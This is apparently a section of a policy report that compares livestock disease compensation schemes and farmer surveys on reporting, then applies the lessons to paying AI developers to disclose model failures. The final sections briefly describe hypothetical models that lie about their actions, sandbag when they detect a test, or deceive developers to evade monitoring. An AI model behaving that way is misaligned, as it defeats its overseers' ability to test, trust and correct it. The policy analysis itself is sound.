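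The government cut the rates in stages. In July, it reduced the payment for a cow over four years old to £350 and for a sow from £75 to £30. From January 2002, it offered farmers free disposal but no payment. Demand fell, though movement restrictions were easing at the same time. The scheme paid £205 million for about two million animals and cost another £164 million to run.

This is the clearest evidence from 2001 that owners responded to a payment. But they were claiming money for animals they couldn't sell, and no claim required them to disclose a disease, so their response isn't evidence that they would have been as quick to report one.

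### Fixing the price in advance

In Britain's first reforms, the ministry drew up a list of 280 approved valuers, began paying them by the hour, and appointed independent monitors. In 2003 it proposed standard rates for all notifiable diseases, based on average market prices before an outbreak. Owners of unusually valuable animals could have them valued in advance at their own expense.

Under such a scheme, farmers would know what they were likely to receive before deciding whether to report, and would have nothing to gain by holding out for more. The flat rates would be too low for better-than-average animals and too high for worse ones, but the errors would no longer grow with every new case.

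Some animals have no useful market price. Few people want to buy a laying hen halfway through her productive life, yet her owner may be relying on months of future eggs. Epp's *Who pays for an AI crisis?* (AI here means avian influenza) compares national schemes as they stood in about 2016. Dutch officials estimated a hen's value from what she had cost to rear and what her eggs would have earned. In the United States, an early formula valued a 19-week-old hen at about $4.25 to $4.50, which egg producers said fell far short of their losses. After they complained, the payment rose to around $6.45. A formula can prevent valuations from creeping upwards, but one that sets the value too low underpays every owner it covers.

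### Paying only for healthy birds

A government can also reduce compensation for owners who delay reporting. In England, compensation for avian influenza covers only healthy birds, so an owner who waits while the disease spreads through the flock receives less. The Dutch rule described earlier has a similar effect because owners receive only part of the value of sick animals and nothing for dead ones.

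The English rule could also punish farmers for the government's delays. In October 2022 the government began basing compensation on the number of healthy birds when officials planned the cull, instead of the number still healthy when they carried it out. Suppose a farmer reports promptly and 9,000 of 10,000 hens, worth £5 each, are healthy when officials plan the cull, but only 4,000 are when the slaughter team arrives. The farmer would have received £20,000 under the old rule and would get £45,000 under the new one. Farmers still have a reason to report quickly, but their compensation no longer depends on how soon the slaughter team arrives.

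This should encourage early reports, but it gives a farmer who has already waited little reason to report. The table uses invented numbers for the same flock. A dealer offers £2 for each bird that still looks healthy, and the farmer doesn't expect to be caught selling in secret. Reporting leads to £15,000 of losses that compensation doesn't cover and that the secret sale would avoid. The last three columns show what the farmer would have left after reporting under different rules.

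| Day | Healthy birds left | Secret sale | Pay for healthy birds only | Pay half for sick birds | Pay in full for every bird |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,900 | £19,800 | £34,500 | £34,750 | £35,000 |
| 3 | 9,000 | £18,000 | £30,000 | £32,500 | £35,000 |
| 5 | 4,000 | £8,000 | £5,000 | £20,000 | £35,000 |
| 7 | 1,000 | £2,000 | −£10,000 | £12,500 | £35,000 |

Paying in full for every bird makes reporting worthwhile on any day but gives the farmer no reason to hurry. Paying only for healthy birds, as the English rule does, rewards speed, but once fewer than 5,000 healthy birds are left, the farmer does better by selling, and that is also when the birds are most likely to spread the virus. Paying half for sick birds, as the Dutch rule does, seems to solve this problem only if they are still alive. Avian influenza kills chickens so quickly that by day 5 most of the 6,000 affected birds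 might be dead, and the Dutch rule would then pay little more than the English one.

If the government guaranteed at least £25,000, half the value of the flock, to any owner who reported, reporting would never be worse than selling in this example. A farmer who reported on day 3 would still get £20,000 more than one who waited a week. But the government would sometimes pay for dead birds, which carries the risk of fraud described earlier.

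A similar rule would be harder to apply to foot-and-mouth disease, because most adult animals survive. Officials could reduce the payment according to the age of the oldest blisters, but Defra says vets struggled to judge their age in 2001. In some herds, the first animals to fall ill had already left. A sheep farmer might also lose money for missing signs that a vet could have missed.

### Audits before the next outbreak

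In the United States, APHIS began requiring commercial poultry farms that had already been infected to pass a biosecurity audit before restocking if they wanted to be eligible for compensation in a future outbreak. This rule took effect in December 2024. Farms close to an infected one also had to pass an audit before bringing in new birds.

Auditing farms before an outbreak is much better for encouraging reports than investigating them afterwards. A farmer who has passed an audit can expect to be paid, and doesn't have to worry that an inspector will refuse the claim over a minor fault such as a dirty boot. If the government looks for faults only after a report, every farmer with an imperfect farm has a reason to hesitate before reporting.

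But a farmer who fails the audit and restocks anyway would get no compensation for reporting. In the example above, reporting would cost this farmer £15,000 on any day, while a sale on day 1 would bring in £19,800. If the audit is accurate, these farms are also the most likely to be infected. Large poultry companies may find it hard to hide thousands of dead birds, so the risk of concealment is probably greater on smaller farms.

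Reducing the payment would be safer than cancelling it. With a 20 percent cut, the farmer who failed to meet the conditions would still have £24,600 after reporting on day 1, compared with £19,800 from selling. By day 3 the advantage of reporting would fall to £3,000, so even a modest cut shortens the time before not reporting pays better.

Judging the audits would require comparing infection rates on farms that passed with rates on similar unaudited farms. Lower rates on the farms that passed would show that the condition improves biosecurity. Showing that it does not discourage reporting would require separate evidence of how far the disease had spread on each farm by the time it was reported.

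### Making farmers share the cost

A levy spreads the cost of compensation across an industry. Epp describes a Dutch scheme in which poultry farmers paid into a fund over five-year periods, up to a ceiling. In a very large epidemic, such as the one in 2003, they covered only the first part of the cost. Farmers paid half the direct losses in Belgium, a quarter in Germany and nothing in France. The European Union paid half in each case.

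A levy doesn't reduce what a farmer receives for reporting, so it shouldn't discourage reports directly. It also does little to encourage precautions on any one farm. If 1,000 farms of equal size share the cost of a £500,000 outbreak, the farm that let the virus in pays £500, like every other farm. To encourage precautions more, the levy would have to be lower for farms with good biosecurity. The British government was considering such a discount by 2005, but its levy proposals had been delayed and taxpayers were still paying.

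A government can also make farmers pay for cleaning. In 2001 the British government paid an average of about £30,000 a farm for cleaning, according to the 2005 audit, and many farmers earned money by doing the work themselves. On one farm, cleaning cost £59,000 although the animals had been worth only £4,000. Dutch farmers had to do much of the cleaning at their own expense, and the disease didn't return in either country, which suggests that Britain could have spent less and still controlled the disease. But a farmer who expects a large cleaning bill has another reason not to report, so making farmers pay could save the government money after one outbreak but delay the first report of the next.

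### Punishing silence

Fines don't require the government to reduce anyone's compensation, but they depend on catching offenders. In 2001 officials identified Burnside Farm as the likely source within three days of the first suspicion, after following about 600 leads. A farmer who starts an epidemic may therefore be quite likely to get caught, but the risk is probably lower for one whose case is among hundreds.

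Waugh received a three-month overnight curfew and a 15-year ban on keeping farm animals, and had to pay £10,000 towards the prosecution's costs. For someone who had worked with pigs since he was 14, the ban may have been the harshest penalty. It is hard to say whether the sentence would deter others, because a farmer who thinks the pigs are merely lame won't consider the penalty for hiding foot-and-mouth disease.

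A fine for reporting late has the same weakness as a payment that falls with delay, because the farmer who finally calls has to pay it. The law could instead reserve the heaviest penalties for owners whose unreported cases officials discover, and let those who come forward late keep at least part of their compensation. Waiting would still cost farmers money, but at every stage they would have more to lose by staying silent than by reporting.

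## Trust, stigma and other reasons for not reporting

Neither compensation nor a fine will influence a farmer who thinks the pigs have an ordinary illness. Other farmers suspect the disease but worry about raising a false alarm, what the neighbours will think, or the officials who will come. If these obstacles matter more than money, a government could pay full market value immediately and still get late reports.

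Norway's campaign against scrapie provides some of the best evidence on farmers' willingness to report disease. In 2002, finding one case meant culling every sheep and goat in the flock and leaving the farm empty for two years. The government paid a standard amount for each animal, covered the cost of cleaning, and kept paying the farm's production subsidies while it stood empty. For *Norwegian farmers' vigilance in reporting sheep showing scrapie-associated signs* (2007), Hopp, Vatn and Jarp sent an anonymous questionnaire to 3,000 randomly chosen sheep farmers in March 2002 and got 1,973 usable replies. Ninety-seven percent of respondents said they would report suspected scrapie, and 71 percent called government compensation for the control measures very important.

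The questionnaire also described a less obvious case, a sheep that didn't recover from listeriosis. This common bacterial infection causes nervous signs similar to those of scrapie, so farmers were supposed to treat such a sheep as a possible scrapie case. Only 21 percent said they would notify the district vet. Another 51 percent would ask their own vet to look again, and the rest would kill the sheep or send it to slaughter. Official figures also suggest underreporting. Hopp and colleagues estimated that at least 800 Norwegian sheep a year died after showing nervous signs of this kind, but there were only 39 reports of suspected scrapie in 2002.

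Farmers who called compensation very important were hardly more likely to notify the vet than the others (22 percent compared with 19). Knowledge of scrapie made more difference. Of the farmers who recognised all five signs on a list, 29 percent would notify the vet, compared with none of the 35 who recognised no signs. The final statistical model included knowledge and a wish for free examinations, but not compensation.

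The survey is good evidence that compensation alone isn't enough to get farmers to report disease, but compensation may still matter. All the farmers were covered by the same scheme, so the survey can't show what they would have done without it.

### Mistaking the disease for something else

In *English Pig Farmers’ Knowledge and Behaviour towards African Swine Fever Suspicion*, only 16.5 percent of the 109 farmers said they would immediately suspect swine fever if they saw fever, lethargy, poor appetite and many deaths. About 67 percent would report the disease quickly once they suspected it. If the two answers were unrelated, about 11 percent of farmers would do both. Persuading every farmer who suspected the disease to report it quickly would raise that share to only 16.5 percent, while teaching every farmer to suspect it from these signs would raise the share to about 67 percent.

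This calculation overstates the problem, because 83 percent of the farmers would call a vet immediately, and the vet might recognise the disease. Still, only a third of the farmers said they knew the signs, and the industry body AHDB Pork had recently cancelled seminars on swine fever and another pig disease for lack of interest.

Ignorance is common elsewhere too. Elbers, Gorgievski-Duijvesteijn and colleagues found that a third of the Dutch pig farmers they surveyed could name at most three signs of classical swine fever, and 7 percent couldn't name any. *African swine fever knowledge, attitudes and practices of pig farmers* reports that only 21 of 71 Caribbean farmers had heard of the disease. Asked what they would do about lethargy, diarrhoea and deaths among their pigs, 38 percent said they would treat the pigs and 28 percent said they would move them within the farm.

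Frightening signs of disease are harder to ignore than mild ones. A Ugandan health official quoted in *Facilitators and barriers to community-based livestock abortion reporting for Rift Valley Fever* said of people who saw that disease that "once they get scared, they report". After a severe avian influenza epidemic in 2003, the Dutch government required owners of laying hens to report if at least 0.5 percent of the flock (50 hens in a flock of 10,000) died on each of two consecutive days. Many farmers disagreed with the rule because they saw no reason to report deaths they attributed to other causes.

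A higher payment may encourage farmers to look harder for disease, as it perhaps did with scrapie in the United States, but they still need to know the signs.

### False alarms

*To report or not to report* (Elbers, Gorgievski-Duijvesteijn and colleagues, 2010) examines why Dutch poultry farmers and vets hesitated to report avian influenza. The researchers held focus groups, interviewed five farmers and four vets, and then posted an online questionnaire, which 33 farmers and 334 vets answered. Twenty-seven percent of the farmers and 7 percent of the vets wanted to be more than 90 percent certain before reporting. Thirty-six percent of the farmers said they would feel awful after a false alarm, and about one in five thought a false alarm was worse than missing a real case. Fewer than 5 percent of the farmers' union's members answered, so these percentages are rough.

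The English survey is consistent with this. Of the 99 farmers who thought a false alarm would still be useful, 72 percent said they would report quickly, compared with two of the ten who didn't think so.

Part of this fear is about money. Forty-seven percent of the Dutch poultry farmers expected a false alarm to hurt the farm financially. Officials could isolate a farm until the test results arrived, usually within 48 hours, and they paid nothing for losses in the meantime.

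Ordinary compensation is a clumsy way to offset the cost of a false alarm because the farmer receives it only if the disease is real. Suppose a farmer thinks there is a 5 percent chance that some sick pigs have swine fever, and a false alarm would cost $2,000 in missed deliveries. Reporting makes financial sense only if, when the pigs do have the disease, it would leave the farmer at least $38,000 better off than keeping quiet. Adding that much to the compensation could make an infection profitable. It would be simpler to cover the $2,000 loss, or to test the pigs without isolating the farm.

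Faster tests might also help. In early 2013, Vergne, Guinat and colleagues surveyed pig farmers online about African swine fever for *Attitudes and Beliefs of Pig Farmers and Wild Boar Hunters Towards Reporting* (2014). They analysed answers from 171 farmers in Bulgaria, 50 in western Russia and 22 in Germany. Overall, 87 percent said they would report a suspected case the same day. The figure was 92 percent among farmers who expected a laboratory result within a week and 78 percent among those who expected to wait longer.

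Vergne and colleagues think the true share of farmers who would report is below 87 percent, because farmers know the law requires reporting and may answer accordingly. The sample also included only farmers who used the internet and chose to take part.

### What the neighbours think

A report of disease is hard to keep secret in the Dutch countryside. To avoid spreading the virus, officials park outside the farm and walk in wearing white protective suits and carrying red suitcases. The land is so flat that people on several other farms may be able to see them. Farmers told Elbers and colleagues that people would assume the first farm to report had poor hygiene or had broken the rules. One thought that farmers who report first "should be made heroes in the public opinion instead of criminals".

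*A socio-psychological investigation into limitations and incentives concerning reporting* (Elbers, Gorgievski and colleagues, 2010) also identified guilt, shame and prejudice as an obstacle to reporting among Dutch pig farmers. The study combined focus groups and interviews with an electronic questionnaire about classical swine fever. The other five themes it identified were ignorance of the early signs, dislike of the control measures, unclear procedures, dissatisfaction with what happened after a report, and distrust of government.

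Vergne and colleagues found that 96 percent of farmers who expected a report to improve their local reputation would report immediately, compared with 74 percent of those who expected it to do damage. In the English survey, the proportions were almost equal, at 65 percent of those who feared for their reputation and 67 percent of the rest. Norwegian farmers who worried about being accused of spreading scrapie were less likely than others to dispose of the suspect sheep without having it examined. Shame may therefore make some farmers hide a disease and others call a vet sooner.

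### Distrust of officials

The Dutch poultry farmers complained that the person who answered the reporting line was an administrator who couldn't discuss the birds' symptoms, and that some state vets knew little about poultry or seemed arrogant. The farmers also knew these officials as inspectors who came to find faults, and remembered being pushed aside during earlier eradication campaigns.

Vergne and colleagues asked farmers to consider possible reasons for not reporting. Of the farmers who said they wouldn't report immediately, 31 percent agreed that mistrust of officials might be a reason, compared with 12 percent of those who said they would. The figures were 47 and 21 percent for fear of government penalties, and 69 and 45 percent for fear that all the pigs would be culled. None of these differences remained in the final model, perhaps because farmers with one worry tended to have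 several. Only 32 farmers said they wouldn't report immediately, too few to separate the effects reliably.

The effect of penalties depends on what the government punishes, so this result is compatible with the Dutch survey, in which 58 percent of poultry farmers called the threat of a penalty for negligence an important reason to report. Fines for hiding disease encourage farmers to report, but they are less willing to do so if the vet's visit could lead to a fine for something else. Participants in the Dutch focus groups wanted the government to stop reducing compensation for administrative mistakes that officials discovered during farm visits.

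Trust is also associated with willingness to report in the United States. *Biosecurity indemnification and attitudes of United States swine producers* (Baye, Zia and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of pig producers conducted between March and July 2022. Producers were more willing to report infected animals promptly if they trusted government agencies, intended to call a vet or saw the disease as a serious risk. Producers with long experience in the industry were less willing, perhaps because they had become complacent. Those who got more of their income from the farm were more willing, although they might seem to have more to lose. Baye and colleagues conclude that tying indemnity to biosecurity would improve compliance, but a survey of attitudes is weak evidence for how producers would respond to a new payment rule.

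Farmers who avoid the authorities may still tell other people about the disease. In *Pastoralists’ utilization and preferences for stakeholders and methods in livestock disease reporting*, herders in northern Kenya said they mainly told other livestock owners, followed by friends and traditional healers. Government animal health workers ranked near the bottom. A government could learn about outbreaks sooner by working with the people herders already tell.

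### Two separate literatures

Most of these surveys didn't vary the payment, so they can't compare its effect with that of trust or shame. Barnes, Moxey and colleagues (2015) found the same gap across the research as a whole in *The effect of animal health compensation on 'positive' behaviours*, for which they reviewed 107 papers in the two months the British government had given them. Economists mostly assumed that farmers respond to money and used models to work out how. Psychologists and sociologists studied trust, knowledge and shame, but rarely considered compensation. Few studies compared what farmers did under different schemes. The main one on reporting was the study of American scrapie payments described earlier.

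The review's summary overstates its evidence by listing "full compensation leads to lax preventative behaviour" among its main points, although according to the text this result comes from simplified models.

One study in the review did consider money alongside other motives. Lupo and colleagues interviewed 89 French oyster farmers who had reported unusual deaths and 27 who hadn't. Compensation for lost production encouraged reporting, but some farmers had grown used to the deaths or didn't know what the reporting scheme was for. Because the researchers knew who had reported, the study is more informative than one that asks farmers about an imaginary outbreak.

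The Dutch evidence shows why opinions about compensation should be checked against behaviour. Fifty-eight percent of the poultry farmers, and 56 percent of 76 pig farmers in the parallel study, agreed that paying less for dead animals than for sick ones was a good incentive to report. Yet in the years after the 2003 epidemic, some poultry farmers waited several weeks to report death rates well above the legal threshold. Elbers and colleagues conclude that compensation isn't a good enough incentive. That seems right for these cases, though there might have been more late reports without the payment rule.

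Recent research has produced more evidence about trust than about payment. The 2026 survey of Dutch cattle farmers by Vredenberg and colleagues found that trust in vets, institutions and other farmers was associated with the intention to report disease, but it didn't test different compensation schemes.

A Thai pilot compared the reports of paid and unpaid people, although they were volunteers watching for disease in their communities rather than farmers facing a cull. Kewprasopsak, Singhapreecha and colleagues (2022), in *A long-term negative effect of monetary incentives on the participatory surveillance*, followed 67 volunteers who were supposed to report daily by smartphone. Forty-nine received 400 baht ($11.50) a month, a phone and free calls, whether or not they reported. The other 18 had refused any payment.

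Five months before the payments ended, the areas with paid volunteers averaged about 24 reports a month and the unpaid areas about 17. Ten months after they ended, the formerly paid areas averaged between six and seven, while the unpaid areas still averaged about 15. Kewprasopsak and colleagues argue that payment had replaced a sense of duty. But people who turn down money to do a public service were probably more committed from the start. The result is a reason to be careful about temporary rewards for information, but it is little evidence about compensation for culled animals.

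### Testing without reporting

Farmers who fear raising a false alarm may be willing to test their animals if they don't first have to declare that they suspect a notifiable disease. The Netherlands tried this in spring 2006, when classical swine fever broke out in Germany near the Dutch border. From 6 April, farmers whose pigs had vague symptoms or were on antibiotics could send blood samples through their vet to the national reference laboratory, according to Elbers, Gorgievski-Duijvesteijn and colleagues in *Toepassing van uitsluitdiagnostiek voor klassieke varkenspest bij a-specifieke klinische problemen op varkensbedrijven*. Officials didn't isolate the farm while it waited for the result.

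*To Report or Not to Report*, a poster by Elbers, Gorgievski-Duijvesteijn and van der Velden, describes a testing scheme in which 156 farms sent samples through 50 veterinary practices in nine weeks. Farmers and vets said they wouldn't have reported a suspected case in the same situation, so the scheme seems to have produced information that the ordinary system would have missed. Without a comparison group, though, we can't tell how many of these farmers tested because of the outbreak across the border. The number of samples also doesn't show whether the scheme would detect an infection earlier.

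A fund financed equally by the government and the industry paid for the laboratory test, but farmers had to pay for the vet and the shipping. Farmers were very unhappy about this, and many said they wouldn't use the scheme again if they had to pay these costs. The costs were tiny compared with the value of a herd, but a farmer who expects a negative result gets little from the test beyond reassurance, and most of the benefit of early detection goes to other farms.

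Testing without isolation is risky because an infected farm can keep moving animals until the result arrives. It may also conflict with European rules, which require farmers to report a suspected case immediately, because officials could regard sending a sample as evidence of suspicion. The Dutch authorities later allowed such tests for avian influenza too, but only when the signs were vague. Farmers with rapidly rising deaths still had to report them.

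Dutch cattle farmers can ask for help without contacting the authorities, because the animal health organisation Royal GD runs a veterinary helpdesk and offers subsidised post-mortem examinations. In Vredenberg and colleagues' survey, vets said they would call the helpdesk at an average of 3.5 deaths a week, well before they would call the authorities. Seventy-seven percent of the farmers had used the helpdesk at least once.

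### Reporting contracts in China

Since 2015, Chinese pig farmers have been able to sign contracts promising the local livestock department, a farmers' cooperative or other farmers that they will report dead pigs. Si, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Influence of contract commitment system in reducing information asymmetry*, surveyed 514 farmers in Hebei, Henan and Hubei provinces between July and September 2018. About 78 percent said they reported dead pigs. Si and colleagues counted a report as prompt if it came within two hours.

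Si and colleagues first estimated which factors were associated with farmers reporting disease at all, and then which were associated with reporting it promptly. Contracts with cooperatives and other farmers were associated with both. Government inspections, reporting subsidies and contracts with the livestock department were associated with reporting, but not with prompt reporting. The researchers suggest that farmers may have been slow to report to the department because they had little trust in its promises of subsidies and compensation.

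Neighbours have good reason to enforce such a contract, since their own pigs may catch the disease. They are also more likely than an official to notice when a farmer fails to report, and they can stop helping or sharing information with a farmer who breaks the agreement. This may explain why contracts with cooperatives and neighbours were associated with reporting among farmers selling fewer than 50 pigs a year, while only the contract with the department was associated with reporting among those selling 500 or more.

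The results don't show that signing a contract made anyone report. Conscientious farmers may be more willing both to sign and to report, and the survey covered all dead pigs, not just suspected cases of notifiable disease. Some of the published figures are also inconsistent, because the overall share of farmers who had a contract with the livestock department is lower than the share in either group. It is given as 60 percent overall, but 80 percent among farmers who reported and 69 percent among those who didn't.

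### Do these obstacles compete with payment?

Of the obstacles to reporting, compensation does least to remove ignorance of the disease. The fear of false alarms is partly financial, since much of it concerns losses that compensation doesn't cover. Free testing works partly by saving farmers money, although it is usually described as an alternative to paying them.

Farmers distrust officials partly because they doubt that officials will pay them, and reliable payment would reduce that doubt. But it would not make an ignorant vet more competent or persuade farmers that a cull was necessary. In the Vietnamese experiment, the threat of a full cull deterred many farmers from reporting even when payment was certain.

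Shame is harder to compensate for with money, and some safeguards against fraud could make it worse. For example, publishing the names of everyone who receives compensation, as the World Bank team recommended, would also identify every owner whose animals had been culled. A government could reduce the stigma by publicly thanking the first farmer to report, if the farmer agreed.

Farmers in Norway or the Netherlands could already expect substantial compensation, so free tests, quicker results and better advice would probably produce more early reports there than a higher compensation rate. Where farmers expect no compensation, these measures would help less, because a farmer who learns from a free test that the herd is infected may sell it sooner.

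## What a payment for disclosing AI failures would require

An AI company can face a choice much like that of a farmer with a sick herd. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic test their models, the programs behind chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude, before and after release. Suppose a developer discovers that a model already on sale will help plan a cyberattack if a user phrases the request in a certain way, or that it lies about what it has done. If nobody outside the company has noticed, the company can tell the authorities or keep selling the model and say nothing.

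The comparison with livestock works best when a developer has found dangerous or deceptive behaviour in its own model that outsiders haven't seen. If a model has already broken into somebody's computers, the victim can report it. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI, defines deception as behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others, including when a model detects a test and deliberately does badly.

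Early warning matters for a slightly different reason than it does on a farm, because swine fever takes time to travel between herds, while every customer gets a model's flaws on the day of release. Disclosure lets customers stop using the model or restrict what it can do, and lets other developers check whether their own models behave the same way.

The idea of paying developers to disclose AI failures is inferred from livestock compensation. Most published proposals take other approaches. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) recommends compulsory insurance for the largest developers, and cites other authors who favour tax incentives for safety, private regulators or shared liability among AI companies.

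### What a company could lose

A company that withdraws a model loses sales until it has a replacement, and some customers may move permanently to a rival. Rivals may also learn from the disclosure how to avoid the same flaw, without paying for the tests that found it. Disclosure can also expose the company to lawsuits.

On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want a court to stop the companies from developing more advanced models (Claims Journal, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, 2026). Their complaint cites company leaders, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei and SpaceX's Elon Musk, on AI's potential to destroy civilisation. It also relies on documented cyberattacks and other harmful actions by AI systems (Swenson, *Advocacy groups sue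 AI giants to freeze new models*, 2026).

A company's lawyers could reasonably conclude that candour gives plaintiffs evidence. But the suit is indirect evidence about the consequences of disclosing a particular failure, because the comments it cites are general warnings that executives chose to make. The case is also only a few weeks old, so nobody knows whether a court will give those warnings any weight.

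If disclosure did make such an order more likely, the expected cost could be very large. For a company worth $100 billion, even one extra percentage point of risk that a court would shut down its main business would mean an expected loss of $1 billion, which no plausible compensation scheme would cover.

Governments are seeking similar orders. In September 2026 Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. OpenAI then said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. In October eight states sued the company, seeking financial penalties and an order barring it from developing self-improving models unless it could ensure they were aligned with human values.

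### Reporting duties in the EU, California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025), and New York's RAISE Act takes effect a year later (Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). EU officials began enforcing the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) lists the maximum fines under the Act.

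| | EU | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 2 to 15 days, under a voluntary code | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Payment to a company that reports | None | None | None |

In both states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

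These duties mostly begin after something has gone wrong. The Californian law (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Three involve actual harm, such as a death after a developer loses control of a model. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The law excludes deception in a test designed to elicit it. New York uses the same definition.

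This exclusion is understandable, since developers might otherwise have to report every successful test. But it also means that a company can find serious deception in a test designed to look for it and have no incident to report. The company must still publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments when it releases a new model, and large developers must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from using models internally. Omitting an alarming result might make a summary misleading, which the law forbids, but developers still have plenty of discretion over what to include.

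The EU code sets reporting deadlines by type of harm: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, and ten for a death. It defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't. Companies include data on near misses only as supporting information when they report a serious incident.

Companies that report get some confidentiality. In California, the public can't obtain incident reports through records requests, and the copies that legislators see may omit trade secrets, according to CalMatters (2025). New York's reports are also exempt from public disclosure, but state officials can send them to the attorney general. The final text of New York's act, published by the State Senate, gives private citizens no new right to sue but leaves their existing legal rights intact.

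The European Commission's position is that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The law firm adds that it is not yet clear whether this will hold in practice. None of these rules gives the company immunity for what it discloses.

### A $600 million disclosure

Suppose disclosing a failure would cost a company $600 million (the numbers here are invented). It would spend $150 million investigating the failure and retraining the model, and lose $250 million in sales in the meantime. Lawsuits and the permanent loss of some customers would each cost another $100 million.

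If the company says nothing, there is a 30 percent chance that somebody finds out. It would then lose the same $600 million and pay a $400 million penalty. The expected cost of hiding the failure is 30 percent of $1 billion, or $300 million, so the company does better by keeping quiet. By the same reasoning as in the farmer's reporting decision, the payment needed to close the gap is

payment = cost of disclosure − chance of discovery × (cost of disclosure + penalty)

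| Change | Expected cost of hiding | Payment needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | $300 million | $300 million |
| Chance of discovery rises to 45 percent | $450 million | $150 million |
| Chance of discovery rises to 60 percent | $600 million | None |
| Penalty rises to $1,400 million | $600 million | None |
| Chance of discovery rises to 45 percent and penalty to $700 million | $585 million | $15 million |

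California's penalties are far too small to make much difference. With a penalty of $1 million, the expected cost of hiding would be about $180 million, and the company would need a payment of $420 million to disclose. Without a payment, the chance of discovery would have to be 99.8 percent for the company to disclose. The EU's maximum fine is larger, and would reach $400 million for a company with a worldwide turnover of about $13.3 billion.

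The chance of discovery may also be low. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation points out in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that California has no systematic way to check whether companies comply, so it has to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's own suspicions.

Confidentiality could encourage disclosure as much as a large payment would. If officials kept the disclosure secret and let the company keep selling the model during the repair, disclosure might cost the company only the $150 million for investigation and retraining. That is half the expected cost of hiding the flaw, so the company would disclose it without being paid. But customers would unknowingly keep using a dangerous model. This might be acceptable for a flaw that appears only in very unusual conditions, but not for one that criminals could easily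 exploit.

### Valuing a model that nobody can sell

Livestock schemes start from the price of an uninfected animal, because thousands of similar animals are sold at market. A withdrawn AI model has no such price, because owners rarely sell anything but access to their models and no two models are quite the same. The company also knows far more than any official about how much the model would have earned.

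The fall in the company's share price would be a poor substitute, because it would also reflect investors' fears about future regulation and the company's other products. California and New York exclude lost share value when calculating whether an incident caused enough property damage to count as catastrophic. A compensation scheme could reasonably exclude it too.

The government could instead pay only for costs an accountant can check: outside testing, retraining, and refunds to customers. In the example, covering the $150 million for investigation and retraining would close half the gap, and raising the chance of discovery to 45 percent would close the rest. The company would still bear its lost sales, as farmers do under most livestock schemes, and this would avoid most of the argument over what those sales would have been.

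Even repair costs need rules, because developers retrain their models anyway and a company might charge the government for work it had already planned. In Britain in 2001, farmers chose their own valuers and valuations rose sharply, which suggests that the government should choose the accountants and publish the formula before anyone makes a claim.

A fixed payment would encourage companies to disclose the failures of models they were about to retire and stay quiet about their best ones, much as poultry farmers surrendered poor birds and sold good ones when every bird brought the same price. Suppose a model earns $50 million a month and the company plans to replace it in two months. Withdrawing it now would cost $100 million, so a standard payment of $300 million would bring a profit of $200 million, ignoring lawsuits and lost customers. Any payment for lost sales would therefore have to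 depend on the model's remaining commercial life, which the company could easily exaggerate.

### What should count as a failure?

A government has little reason to pay companies for reports the law already requires, provided it can enforce the law. Payment would be most useful for failures the law doesn't cover, especially near misses and deception found in tests. But if every odd answer in a test qualified for payment, companies could submit thousands of them.

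One possible threshold would require that the behaviour could contribute to serious harm and that the model is on sale or used for important work inside the company. A company loses little by publishing a failure found in an early experimental model, even if the failure is scientifically interesting, so it doesn't need compensation.

The claim should date from the first report, not from final confirmation. Otherwise a company would have reason to spend months confirming the failure before telling anyone. New York's law is a useful model because its 72-hour limit can begin when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred.

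The scheme would need separate rules for false alarms, because a strange result may come from a mistake in the test, and a company that reports it promptly could still lose customers. The scheme could let a developer send evidence to an outside laboratory before making a formal disclosure, just as the Dutch farmers could test pigs without declaring a suspected outbreak. The developer's lawyer could also ask whether a described failure would qualify for payment, without naming the company or the model.

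### There is no blood test for deception

A laboratory can detect swine fever virus in a blood sample, and a second laboratory can repeat the test. No comparable test exists for deception in an AI model. Evaluators can observe what a model does in particular situations, but its answers may vary between runs and with small changes in the instructions.

If a model misbehaves once in every 1,000 runs, an outside evaluator who repeats the test 1,000 times has a 37 percent chance of never seeing the misbehaviour. After 3,000 runs the chance falls to 5 percent. Those figures assume that the evaluator has reproduced the original conditions exactly and that the model doesn't recognise the test. A deceptive model might behave well because it is being tested, so a negative result is much weaker evidence than a negative blood test.

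A scheme that paid only for failures an evaluator could reproduce would refuse some honest claims. The scheme could also accept the developer's original records as evidence, including the instructions given to the model, its full responses and the number of runs in which it behaved normally. The evaluator would need access to the exact version that failed, since retraining might remove the behaviour. Officials would still have to decide whether the failure was serious, and experts may disagree about that.

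Whoever confirms a failure shouldn't also have to pay the compensation. During the swine fever epidemic, China's local governments were responsible for both confirming the disease and paying farmers, so they could save money by not finding it. An evaluator who depends on AI companies for work may have a different conflict of interest, because a company that expects compensation will want the failure confirmed, while one that is denying a failure will want the evaluator to find none.

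The EU has some of the necessary institutions. Its AI Office can demand access to models for evaluation, and a panel of 60 independent experts supports its work. But the office can also order corrective measures and impose fines. A company might be more willing to send its evidence to a laboratory that had no power to punish it.

### Who would pay, and how quickly

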